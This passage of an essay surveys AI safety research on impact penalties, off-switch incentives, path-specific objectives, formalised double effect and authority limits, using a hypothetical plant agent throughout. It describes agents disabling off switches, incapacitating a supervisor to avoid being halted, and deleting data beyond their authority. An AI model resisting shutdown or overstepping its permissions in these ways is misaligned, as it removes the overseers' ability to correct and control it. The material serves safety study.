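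One can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no penalty to avoid. But this baseline causes a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

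Krakovna and colleagues preferred a baseline that compares the outcome at each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This removes the incentive to offset, but it can miss delayed harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore returned to a baseline that runs from the beginning rather than from the latest action.

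The 2020 paper also defines an interference incentive. An agent has one if some policy would score better than the default course of action when the agent is rewarded only for avoiding side effects, not for its task. It then has a reason to depart from the default that has nothing to do with its task. Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only to the extent that the default would also have left those tasks achievable. They prove that this removes interference incentives in deterministic environments, where nothing happens by chance.

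The proof covers only the reasons that the remedy itself adds. The plant agent would no longer stop the demolition to protect its score, but it would still gain 15 a day from the fainting. The proof also needs somebody to choose the default. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If the default is to do nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats looks harmless by comparison.

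### Penalties and the off switch

Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing options. An agent that prevents its own shutdown gains options, because a system that is switched off can't do anything. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalise change in either direction. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

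Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where *R* is the task reward, *λ* sets the weight, and Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅).

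Suppose that pressing the stop button also shuts down the plant agent, and that the only auxiliary goal is to be running tomorrow. The agent can expect 0.8 on this goal with the air on and 1 with the air off. Dividing the change of 0.2 by the scale of 0.8 gives 0.25. Multiplying by a *λ* of 64 gives a penalty of 16, so the agent leaves the air on. If the penalty counted only decreases, it would be zero, and the agent would turn the air off.

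Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent would be shut down within two steps unless it disabled an off switch. Agents using standard learning, relative reachability, or a version of the team's own method that penalised only decreases all disabled the switch. The agent using the full method didn't, and it also avoided the damage that the other four worlds tested for. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough for good results, but real environments are far more complicated than these grids.

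The full method needed to look several steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step disabled the off switch, because it could still disable the switch after doing nothing for one step. The penalty for disabling it was therefore 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would have made it about 250.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains as well as losses can stop an agent from making improvements. If the plant agent replaced a faulty part that had a 0.2 chance of shutting it down, its ability to run tomorrow would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the penalty would be 16, the same as in the case of the fainting supervisor. The smoke doesn't affect whether the agent runs tomorrow, so it adds no penalty until the owners add a goal that depends on healthy neighbours.

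### Penalties on language models

Recent work applies simpler penalties to agents built on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. In cases designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback about the code that a favour had broken instead helped agents keep granting favours in safer ways, which is possible when the harm is a side effect and the favour doesn't depend on it.

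*RLVP* (2026) rewards a model for the outcome of a task and separately penalises bad steps. The training rules include reading something before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, models trained this way almost never broke the rules and still finished most tasks. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold, but the small model tested there rarely solved the tasks either way.

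The paper calls these rules "outcome-neutral", meaning that an agent can follow them and still succeed, so breaking them gains it little beyond convenience. The results are encouraging for careless damage like the deleted databases, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that can't reach its goal without the harm. Developers also have to train the behaviour in the form in which the agent will act, since the model Jaipersaud and Creager tested chose harm more often in tool calls than in written answers.

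### Removing the credit

The owners could make the fainting useless instead of penalizing it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it by deliberate action. Their example is a person's political beliefs. It would be a mistake to reward a recommender system for giving its users the right beliefs, but we can try to make sure it has nothing to gain by changing them.

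Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed in the way it would have under some default action. In symbols, if *Z* is the delicate part and *ā* is the default, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*U*(*a*, with *Z* as *ā* would have left it)]

A path-specific objective resembles the guarantee test in reverse. The test adds the benefit of the harm to the value of the alternative action, while the objective leaves that benefit out of the value of the harmful action, so the agent has no reason to choose the harm.

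In the plant example, the supervisor is the delicate part and leaving the air on is the default. The owners score every action as if the supervisor were awake and had a 0.2 chance of pressing the button. Cutting the air then yields 80 − 5 = 75, compared with 80 for leaving it on, so the agent leaves it on. The owners don't have to work out how large a penalty to set, and the agent would still leave the air on if the plant earned 1,000 a day.

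But an agent that can cut the button's wire at a loss of 1 would still expect 99, because that gain doesn't come through the supervisor. The owners can prevent this by treating whether anyone halts the plant as the delicate part. Cutting the wire then yields 79, forging the message 77 and using the sleeping pill 73, all below 80. This also works against methods the owners never thought of, because every way of making the plant unstoppable gets its value from preventing a halt.

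The method does not affect the smoke. Cheap fuel still yields 90 against 80, and treating the neighbours' health as delicate doesn't change this, because the agent gained nothing through their health. On a causal influence diagram, the method cuts the path from the decision through the harm to the utility, and a side effect has no such path.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. A long path gives 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. The researchers made some of the agent's actions random, and if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. The objective keeps it from using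 the person as a means but gives it no reason to pull them out. Similarly, if the plant's supervisor fainted from an illness, the agent would keep the plant running and have no reason to call a doctor.

The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to affect it. Suppose fumes from the cheap fuel leak into the control room and put the supervisor to sleep. The agent burns the fuel for the 10 and gets no credit for the sleeping supervisor, but it still ends up running a plant that nobody can stop. Disabling the supervisor is now a side effect rather than a means, and it is just as dangerous.

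Farquhar and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making people type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion, while a password prevents both. Removing the credit suits things that can survive accidents but not deliberate attack, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that proving something belongs in this group is an open problem. Someone also has to decide what is delicate and draw the diagram, which brings back the closeness problem. For effects that unfold over several steps,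 experiments alone can't determine what would have happened to the delicate part, although a simulation can.

Owners who can't calculate such an objective might reward the agent for accepting a halt, though this would not reduce the smoke. If the agent received 100 on a halted day, leaving the air on would be worth 100 and cutting it only 95. A reward below 75 is too small to protect the supervisor, and one above 100 gives the agent a reason to get the plant halted. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, the option to report a blocked route was a rough version of this remedy.

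### Rules against harm as a means

A few researchers have tried to build the principle of double effect itself into machines. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed only three frameworks that applied double effect.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), one of the three, states the principle in formal logic so that a theorem prover can check an action against it. Its conditions are close to Mangan's four. The main change is that the action's net benefit must exceed a chosen amount *γ*, instead of there having to be a proportionately grave reason for the action.

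They also describe an extra condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation and can't avoid the action. They left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives. The omission matters for the smoke, which the agent could easily avoid by burning clean fuel.

Without this condition, whether the rule allows the smoke depends on the total benefit. If the owners value each of the four illnesses at −3, the total benefit of burning the fuel is 10 − 12 = −2, and the rule forbids it. If they value each illness at −2, the total is 2, and the rule allows it whenever *γ* is below 2. So the principle weighs side effects against benefits, much as a penalty does, but it forbids harm as a means whatever the benefit.

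A remedy for harm as a means has to recognise the means first. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat one event as a means to another if the second would no longer happen once we delete every statement about the people and things involved in the first. This test works for the man on the footbridge, because without him nothing stops the trolley. But if we delete every statement about the plant's supervisor, nobody is left to press the button and the plant runs as before, so the test does not count the fainting as a means of keeping the plant running.

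The same problem will arise with eliminative harm generally, since the agent would be better off if the victim had never been there. The condition on intention could still catch the fainting, but only if the system's records show that the agent intended it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of means "far from perfect", but they mention a different problem, which involves events that share an object. In the plant example, a better repair would be to hold the supervisor's state fixed instead of deleting the supervisor, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did when they revised the earlier test of intention.

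They suggest that developers could add their checker to an existing system of any design, as long as the system exposes a few parameters. That condition is hard for a language model to meet, because it doesn't come with a list of its intentions or of the value it places on each effect.

Even a perfect checker might not be enough. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that an AI could follow the rules of a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. His subject is deontology, the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, which seems a natural choice for machines because it usually includes strong rules against harming people. He calls an AI morally aligned if it can apply a set of rules to almost any choice, the rules largely guide its behaviour, and they have a good claim to being moral. He calls it safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger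 anyone. A dishonest, abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can talk to may be safe without being morally aligned, while an AI that sacrifices many test subjects for the greater good may satisfy a well-known moral theory without being safe.

D'Alessandro thinks that safety should come first when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not an extinction. People also can't be very confident that an AI is acting on the right principles. The rules must be correct, the training must have instilled them, and the AI must apply them properly and approximate them well in cases too hard to work out. If each of these four conditions had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 66%.

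Double effect's ban on harm as a means would rule out killing people to win a war with them, but not the deaths that Christiano considered most likely in an AI takeover, which are mostly side effects of AIs racing each other for resources. An AI following double effect could still cause those deaths if it thought its reasons were grave enough, and an AI that overrates its own project will think they are.

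### Limits on what the agent may do

Owners can also restrict the agent's authority without changing its goal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats unrequested changes as a problem of authority, because the steps make sense for the goal but the user never approved them. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. A test that writes the limits into the prompt doesn't measure this ability, because the agent only has to compare its actions with the text.

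*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each office task a set of authorised changes and checks every change the agent makes against it. Several models completed most of the tasks but differed sharply in how often they went beyond their authority. The record of a violation shows which object the agent changed and which limit it broke, so a developer can usually tell whether the agent picked the wrong item, did more than the user asked, or acted before settling something ambiguous. These failures need different repairs, but none of the repairs requires knowing whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

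Requiring approval helps in incidents like PocketOS. If the agent had needed approval to delete the storage volume, somebody could have prevented both the deletion and the loss of the data. Approval protects less when the person who gives it doesn't see the consequences, as when Grigorev let his agent run the command that destroyed his course platform.

Suppose the plant's owners let the agent choose the fuel but not touch the ventilation. The agent can't cut the air, but if it also draws up the staff timetable, it can schedule the supervisor's training for the busiest days without exceeding its authority. So the owners also need to limit the purposes the agent may pursue, for example with a rule that it may not reduce anyone's ability to halt the plant. The smoke breaks none of these limits, because the owners authorised the choice of fuel. The neighbours were never asked, and limits set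 by the owners protect them only if the owners choose to do so.

### Several remedies at once

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines separate remedies in one agent. A corrigible agent accepts correction, including being switched off. The paper's agent is scored separately on five things: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact on the world, and doing the task. The impact score extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything.

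The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any safety score. This is possible because the task score has an upper limit. If the plant agent's daily earnings could never exceed 110, a penalty of 200 for interfering with the stop button would outweigh any gain from doing so, however strict the supervisor became. The paper's guarantee holds with high probability even if the agent has learned each score slightly wrongly. It doesn't cover an agent that someone has tampered with. The paper proves that no general procedure can determine whether such an agent will ever violate the safety conditions, although a procedure can certify its behaviour over a limited period.

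Giving a rule strict priority over earnings works better for protecting the stop button than for limiting smoke. Owners may well want an agent that never disables its supervisor for any amount of money. But even the clean fuel might produce a little smoke that made one neighbour cough on still days. If low impact took strict priority over earnings, and the agent counted the cough as an impact, it would have to close the plant, even if the neighbour worked there and wanted it open. People accept some side effects when the reason is good enough, so the owners would have to decide how much weight to give a cough against a day's earnings.
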